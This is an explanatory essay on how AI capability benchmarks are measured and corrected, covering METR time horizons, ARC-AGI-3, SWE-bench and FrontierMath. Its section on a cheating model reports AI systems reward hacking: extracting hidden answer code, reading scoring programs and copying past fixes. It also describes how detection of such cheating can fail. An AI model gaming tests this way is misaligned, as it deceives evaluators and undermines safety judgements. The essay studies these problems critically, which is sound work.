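METR did not measure the values in the last two rows, which assume that the curve keeps its shape. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current values, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

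So the same results can describe a model that does nearly five hours of work or one that does seven minutes. The lower rows are more relevant to someone who plans to use the output unchecked, and the top row to someone who worries that a model could do dangerous research with as many attempts as it likes. The philosopher Toby Ord highlighted the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), though he also thought that such a clear trend suggested METR was measuring something real. The choice of success threshold made little difference to the trend in the original data, where 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207.

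A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't give it an even chance on every task of that length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The length of a time horizon depends on whose time METR counts. Kwa and colleagues had some repairs to METR's own software done by both its regular maintainers and outside contractors like those who had timed the main tasks. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR therefore compares a horizon to the work of a new hire or a freelancer, who doesn't know the project. The contractors' own horizon, calculated by the method used for models, was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for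 up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues attributed this partly to a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to something easier.

### New tasks and a steeper trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute.

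| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means the horizon grows by a factor of about 7 a year instead of 4.6. Most of the models behind the two trends are the same, and none of those had improved between the two measurements. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, said the most important news in the update was that METR's estimates of AI progress had become much faster.

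METR thought that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria". It did not present the change as a discovery about AI, and the new doubling time was within the old margin of error.

To find out how much the change of software mattered, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Regnault made the same kind of check on thermometers when he changed the glass and kept the mercury. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those are large differences for identical tasks, though some of them may be due to chance. METR found statistically significant differences only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with the old software. It concluded that the new tasks and random variation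 explained most of the changes in the table.

### The March correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explained later that month that the procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following noise in the data, but this one made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest task lengths, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer task length still. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons, so the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 7 minutes calculated from it, were probably too low.

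Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of such penalties in 2025 and found that they hardly changed the trend. A year later, models were passing so many of the tasks that the curve's shape depended more on METR's assumptions.

METR's post gives an example in which better results lower a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but when METR recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, the horizon dropped to 9 hours. The formula treats a strong model's failure on a very easy task as extremely unlikely, so it can fit a few such failures only by flattening the whole curve, which raised the horizon here. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours, the promise would have covered the actual model but not the hypothetical one that did better.

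The same post works through other defensible choices for Claude Opus 4.6:

- Different shapes of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
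- Correcting for errors in the human times could cut the horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of this. It estimated that one person's time for a task is usually within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four.

These adjustments generally stay inside the published margin of error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. METR considers the limited selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The March correction is an example, since 20% is small compared with the error METR had already reported.

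### Running out of long tasks

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were passing too many of the tasks for METR to measure their limits. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

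The shortage of tasks was already known in December 2025, when *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One of the original paper's authors, in a comment that appears with *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that they had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for showing a trend over six years, but it left few tasks for estimating any single model's horizon, especially for the most capable models.

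Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. They think extending it beyond 30-hour tasks would be difficult.

### A model that cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with three very different estimates.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
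| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR used "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

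METR already had a rule for handling cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) stated that METR regularly checked for successful cheating and excluded it from its reported results, though it might miss some. "Exclude" could mean leaving the attempt out, which gives 71 hours for Sol, or counting it as a failure, which gives 11.3. The 2026 post is clearer, and says METR's standard methodology is to mark cheating attempts as failures. METR could therefore have followed its rule and published only the 11.3-hour figure.

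It had good reason not to. The time horizon is meant to measure what a model can do, and an attempt that ends in cheating is mainly evidence of what the model tends to do. Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. If it cheated only where it would otherwise have failed, 11.3 hours is about right. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids choosing between these assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect a strong model's score.

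The rule had mattered less when cheating was rare. Kwa and colleagues mentioned models using forbidden methods on one task, and said that cheating did not meaningfully affect their results. In 2025, METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's attempts on HCAST, the largest group of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. This may be because models could read the whole scoring program there. Cheating was already concentrated in the long tasks. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item credited to Smith on a site that labels the text AI-generated, reports that METR gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counted as success. If that is right, the scoring rule changed the result by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4, compared with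 at least 24 for Sol.

To apply the rule, someone has to recognise cheating. METR's 2025 post describes a programming task in which models often wrote code to read the answers, which they wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as cheating, but acknowledged that this was debatable when there were no answers to read. Detection was also unreliable. METR compared two methods on one set of attempts: checking for suspiciously high scores, and using an AI model to read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, but the transcript reading found two more that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the transcript reading missed. METR now has several people review the attempts that its software or staff have flagged. If a model cheats successfully and nothing is flagged, nobody reviews the attempt and it counts as a pass.

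METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of four added instructions, and found that asking it not to cheat made almost no difference. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), apparently from this experiment, gives a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended. With 20 attempts each, o3 would have cheated 16 times and 19 times, a difference that could easily be chance. METR still believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so some of the cheating it detected in Sol may reflect METR's own instructions.

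METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the most serious level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. Without a reliable time horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Much of the evidence for an outside check therefore came from the developer, though this may well have been the best judgement available. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

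### Whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress

The time-horizon chart gives the same space to every doubling of human time, which makes sense if each doubling makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it does. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models passed it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed.

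Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. A curve allowed to bend in this region predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line by every measure tried. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same results.

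Early thermometer makers had the same trouble with evenly spaced degrees, but Nguyen and Fithian have a second source of evidence, the models' passes and failures.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability as a number with no units, and after rescaling, those numbers almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. By assuming a straight line, METR may therefore have measured general ability on these tasks quite well but expressed it in hours that are wrong for some models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, doesn't use hours. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but most people will find "167 points" harder to interpret than "five hours".

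Both scales are conventions. On Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, equal steps mean equal changes in the log of the odds of success. Someone who wants to know what work a model can take over needs the hours, with the bend corrected. For comparing the speed of progress in two periods, the ability scale is safer because it doesn't assume that human time and AI difficulty rise together. That assumption has failed elsewhere. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another group found only a weak one across a broad range of office and other economically useful work. For longer software tasks, the relation between human time and AI difficulty could have another flat stretch or a steep one, and the present data can't show whether it will.

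### Revising the measure or keeping it fixed

The first argument for revising openly is that METR found faults in its method. If it had frozen the method in March 2025, it would still be using tasks with bad instructions and a penalty that raised the strongest models' horizons. It would also have far fewer long tasks. With the new ones, the top of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR published the old and new values together, kept a dated list of changes, and released its data and code, which let Nguyen and Fithian check its work. The January changes generally raised recent models' horizons and the March changes lowered them, so it is hard to argue that METR was revising towards a preferred answer.

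Even an honest revision can make a comparison unreliable. METR chose the new tasks after seeing how models did on the old ones, with no written rule for which tasks to admit, and the growth rate changed. Forecasts are especially sensitive to that rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving a model's horizon delays the predicted arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by about 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. January's new tasks therefore matter more to forecasters than March's correction. The horizon itself and the treatment of cheating matter more to a developer deciding whether one model is safe to release.

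METR could have written down more of this beforehand without committing to a fixed set of tasks. A rule for adding tasks would have made it easier to tell whether the trend or the task selection had changed. METR could also have said how much cheating would make a horizon unusable, so that readers knew before Sol's results when to expect no figure.

The best way to protect the comparison is to run old models on the new tasks, as METR did for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were never near the frontier and others because they needed different software or were no longer available. The long trend line still uses the original values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR tested the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew both models, so nobody outside the company can now repeat those measurements.

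## Public benchmarks whose rules were corrected after use

METR writes, runs and scores its own test, so it can change the method whenever it finds a fault. Public benchmarks seem harder to change. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace them to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to know whether the AI projects it paid for were progressing. It gave researchers the same problems and data, then scored their programs on unseen examples. Modern benchmarks keep that arrangement and add a public leaderboard, so the organisers choose the tasks and the scoring rule before anyone has a result.

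Three well-known benchmarks started out this way and still needed correcting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, SWE-bench Verified tests how well models repair software, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently an AI system learns something unfamiliar. It has 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player, human or AI, knows which moves are available but has to work out the rules and the aim. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, 25 of the games are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. For each level that a model completes,

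level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)².

A model that takes 100 moves where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%, not 10%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's scores with two harnesses (the software around a model during a test).

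| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward any notes it writes, but loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built into its API, the interface customers' software uses to call the model. These features keep the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, they replace it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

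With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model with no private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness lets it keep. If so, the Standard scores depend in large part on how well Astra takes notes in its visible replies.

### When ARC Prize wrote its rule on harnesses

ARC Prize had a rule about harnesses from the start. Its paper said that the official leaderboard would not use them and that every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. People can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, so a leaderboard that allowed such harnesses would partly rank the people who built them. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, while in another it scored 0% either way.

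But some software has to pass moves between a model and a game, so "no harness" could only mean a very simple harness. The paper also accepted that a model might use its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize couldn't see them, and predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up there. It didn't specify how to treat a memory feature that the API offers and the tester can switch on or off.

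In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When two OpenAI staff switched on retained reasoning and compaction and ran Sol on the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

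OpenAI defends the second harness by saying that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product run with both settings on. A customer who wants to know what Sol can do should therefore test it that way. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that human and AI players received identical information, but the humans could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

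ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings that any API customer can use fair, as distinct from harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He admitted that providers with different settings would be harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

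Chollet had stated the principle about five weeks before Astra came out, but ARC Prize did not announce that it would report both harnesses from then on until it published Astra's scores. Its current testing policy cites those scores as an example. The order matters because Astra set a new record with one harness and got a nearly perfect score with the other. If ARC Prize had published a dated policy in August, there would have been no reason to suspect that it chose its categories to suit the result.

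The same policy caps the cost of each commercial model's run on the games at $10,000. The published costs of Astra's runs range from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. Either ARC Prize waived the cap or the policy is out of date, and a reader can't tell which.

### What each score is good for

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models like for like because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. If each company used its own memory system, a gap between two models' scores could come from the memory systems rather than the models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made a similar choice for a coding benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing all models with one simple command-line setup instead of each developer's own.

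An identical interface can still suit some models better than others. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with only its notes. That may be true of general intelligence, but it doesn't make the comparison between today's models fairer.

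The Standard score is better for judging how much Astra improved on Sol, because both models were scored with that harness (62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol). The Provider Adapter score is more useful for judging what a customer can get out of Astra. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% Provider Adapter score with Sol's 7.8% Standard score, so the gap they reported reflected a change of harness as well as a change of model. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. In July, The Decoder had made a similarly mismatched comparison between Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's figure came from the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores.

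OpenAI also chose which reasoning effort to report after the results were in, though this choice matters less. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches its score at maximum effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, the highest of the six scores.

### The April rescoring

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on 14 April, three weeks after the March launch, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the human baseline for a level was the second-best player's number of moves, and a model's score on each level was capped at 100%. The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and the cap is 115%.

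The foundation gave reasons for both changes. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution, so a lucky run could set a baseline that nobody else could reach by reasoning. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%. People had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games by then, and ARC Prize says it used that data to test its scoring.

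The new baseline can greatly raise a model's score on a single level. Suppose the second-best person took 10 moves, the median person took 14, and a model took 20. The model's score rises from (10/20)², or 25%, to (14/20)², or 49%, with no change in its play. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That figure can't hold for every model on its launch table, because three of the four still scored below half a percentage point after the change.

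All the leading models scored close to zero in April, so the foundation had no obvious reason to favour one of them. The change mattered once Astra arrived. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human efficiency on this measure. Under the March rule, Astra would have had to beat the second-best player.

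ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread, because it means that at least two people finished each game. In one public game only 2 of 14 players finished, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. The forum post *momom2's shortform* is right that "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" measure different things. The first is the percentage of games that at least two people finished, and the second is an efficiency score. The post goes too far in calling the contrast basically p-hacking, because ARC Prize published its rule and much of its human data, and nothing suggests that it tried out rules until one gave the contrast it wanted.

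The squared formula also reflected ARC Prize's guess that models might solve the games but take many more moves than people. ARC Prize now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The models' main difficulty was understanding the games, and a simple count of completed levels would have shown most of that difficulty.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

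SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a reported fault that has since been fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patched code is then run through two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second group checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

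Some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers independently checking each one. OpenAI kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified, and developers quoted scores on it for the next 18 months.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

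About 49 of those had tests that were too narrow. The task in one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Someone who solves the problem with a function of another name fails before the tests start. About 26 others had tests that were too wide. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

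These 82 problems limit how well an honest solver can do. Suppose a perfect engineer solves every problem as described, without having seen the original fix, and passes each faulty test with probability q by happening to guess what it wants. The engineer can expect

score = 418/500 + (82/500) × q = 83.6% + 16.4% × q.

If the faulty tests are impossible to pass by skill or guessing, the highest score an honest solver can get is 83.6%. If an honest solver guesses right on those tests a quarter of the time, it is 87.7%. The best model had scored 80.9% by then. With 500 problems, the margin from chance alone is about 3.5 points either way, so that model may already have been performing as well as an honest solver could on this benchmark.

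A model could score well above 83.6% only by guessing luckily or remembering the answers, and OpenAI found signs that models remembered them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

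OpenAI's audit covered only problems that a strong model, o3, had trouble with. The tests on the other 362 problems can't be impossible, since o3 kept passing them, but some may accept repairs that don't work. The audit could therefore show that scores were too low on some problems, but it was poorly suited to finding where they were too high.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes its problems or answers. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its code and fixes have been public for years and AI developers train models on that kind of code.

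OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the problem's description and fix, including line numbers. Each of the three models could reproduce the fix or exact details for at least some problems. OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 problems affected, so nobody can adjust the scores for contamination.

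Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If the tests accepted every working repair, a model that remembered the original repair would have less advantage over a skilled model that did not. But when a test requires `get_annotation`, remembering the original repair may be the only reliable way to pass.

Keeping the test private helps, but ARC Prize found that it isn't enough. The two earlier versions of its benchmark had private test puzzles similar in style to a public set. A developer could have a model generate puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of them without seeing the private ones. ARC Prize believes that this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of numbers with no mention of the benchmark, used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, including "Green (3)"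 and "Magenta (6)". This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that raised its score. ARC Prize responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

### The replacement was faulty too

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems and longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems, which AI agents and human engineers then examined. The ag, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the benchmark). The engineers, with five reviewing each problem, found 249 (34.1%).

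The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken problem rejected correct work, an honest solver could have expected at most 72.6% by the agents' count of broken problems, or 65.9% by the engineers'. To score 80.3%, the best model must have passed at least 56 broken problems by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken problems have tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete repair, but the agents found only about 30 of these, and the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in about 69. Lenient tests alone therefore can't account for the score. The model must also have passed problems with other faults, either by guessing well or by knowing something about the answer.

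The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. METR's long tasks had a similar problem with cheating.

This also weakens the case for treating 83.6% as a hard limit on SWE-bench Verified scores. An honest solver could expect that score if skill did not help it pass the faulty tests, but real models had other ways to pass them.

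OpenAI first tried to repair SWE-bench, then abandoned the repaired version for a replacement, and then abandoned the replacement. It sells coding models that compete on these scores, so it has a stake in which benchmark is used. But its examples of bad tests are public, so anyone can check them.

### FrontierMath and the errors nobody could reach

FrontierMath uses problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve, with answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of the problems. By comparison, OpenAI found 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems to be faulty.

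Errors on that scale can be hard to notice while models are weak. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 42% of the problems, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. A model that can solve 5% of the problems then scores about 3%, and the two-point loss looks like noise, but a model that can solve all of them scores only 58%. The errors also shrink the measured gap between two strong models, so a real gap of 10 points appears as about 6. These figures show the worst case, because in practice some errors would be less damaging than a wrong answer.

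OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, so Astra missed one. This leaves the test saturated, because the next model can improve by only one problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an older example, a handwritten-digit recognition test on which current methods score 99.87%.

A benchmark's scores can still vary after its questions are corrected. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five changed figures. The FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was first 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, but the first change to Fable 5.1's score was nearly ten points.

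### What has to hold before a score supports a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what anyone has to assume in order to draw a conclusion from a benchmark. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for further assumptions, and I is the inference. The most modest inference is that a model would do about as well on more problems from the same source. Even this needs three conditions. The test data must be independent of the models, the problems must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them.

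SWE-bench Verified fails the first condition on any problem whose fix the model saw in training. It may not meet the second either, because problems from the same project share code and testing habits, so its 500 problems from 12 projects provide less evidence than 500 unrelated ones would. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is weakest on the third, since each of its 43 problems is worth more than two percentage points.

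The faulty tests, however, break none of these conditions. If a sixth of the problems have bad tests, and a sixth of the next 500 from the same source would too, the score correctly predicts the score on the next 500. It misleads only people who use it to judge whether the model can repair software. That inference requires the tasks and their marking to represent the skill itself, a requirement Freiesleben and Zezulka call content validity. They advise researchers to state the inference first, list its assumptions, gather evidence on each, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

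Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that benchmark authors seldom go that far. They also report that 38% of the benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which makes contamination more likely. The checklist they drew from these findings should help authors with vague definitions and missing error bars, but their reviewers examined articles about benchmarks, not every question and test inside them. A benchmark could pass such a review even if its tests require a function name that the task description never mentions.

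### Whether earlier checking would have found the faults

Several of these faults were detectable before any strong model appeared. Anyone comparing the diagram tool's tests with its description could have noticed the missing name. ARC Prize could have run a few models with their memory features on and off before the launch, though with every score near zero it might have seen no difference. A larger trial with human players could have shown how luck affected the second-best baseline.

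At least 82 faulty problems got into SWE-bench Verified even though three reviewers had checked each one. Reading a test is a poor way to find out whether it is fair, because the reader usually knows the official solution and can take its details for granted. A better check is to have people solve the problem from the description alone and see whether they pass. ARC Prize did this and left out any game that fewer than two people could finish. SWE-bench started with a much weaker guarantee, which was that the original programmer's fix passed the tests that came with it.

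Having engineers solve all 500 problems would have been expensive, but in 2024 OpenAI could have had them solve a random sample of 50, without help from AI, and that would have been enough to show that the benchmark had a problem. With 82 faulty problems among the 500, such a sample would contain about eight, and the chance of it containing none is roughly 1 in 10,000.

Strong models mattered most for finding the individual faults. At least one in six problems in SWE-bench Verified was faulty, but among the problems that o3 kept failing, three in five were, so the engineers could use the model's failures to decide where to look. OpenAI now argues that better models make flaws easier to detect, because they can run the tests and read through many failed attempts at low cost. The engineers still found more broken problems in SWE-Bench Pro than the agents did. Mathematicians could in principle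 have checked every FrontierMath answer beforehand, but that would have meant paying specialists to solve the hardest problems a second time.

Contamination is different because it depends on models that did not exist when the benchmark was finished. The SWE-bench team could foresee that public fixes would end up in training data, but nobody could measure the effect until a model had trained on them. In 2023, the team could have set a date or a score at which somebody would check, such as the first time a model passed 70%. OpenAI began its audit after progress had slowed, when the best models were already within a few points of the highest score they could reach without having trained on the fixes.

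## A biology trial whose main outcome was fixed beforehand

The organisers of a benchmark can fix its questions in advance, but whoever reports the results still chooses which score to report, as OpenAI did when it announced Astra. Medical researchers have dealt with a more serious version of this problem for decades, and pre-registration is one of their main remedies. When they register a trial, they name a primary outcome, which is the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and usually some secondary outcomes. Anything they add later is exploratory, so it can suggest what to test next but doesn't count as a test.

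### Why choosing the outcome afterwards misleads

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot helps students, when in fact the chatbot makes no difference. A statistical test at the usual 5% level will still report an effect about one time in 20. If the company measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If the company then publishes only that outcome, readers will think there was a 1 in 20 chance of getting it by luck. Real outcomes usually overlap (students with better essay marks tend to have better exam marks), so the true chance would be lower than 64%. It would still be above 5% unless all 20 outcomes measured the same thing.

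A statistician can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, a significance level of 0.25% for each brings the overall chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. But the statistician has to know how many tests were run, and without a registered plan only the company knows that.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by checking the results after each batch of participants and stopping as soon as they see a significant effect. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), sees the same problem in audits of AI systems. An auditor who tries enough definitions of fairness, or enough groups of people, can make a fair system look biased or a biased one look fair. Her general rule is that people don't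 have good grounds for a claim if they have done little to find out whether it is wrong.

### Heart trials before and after registration

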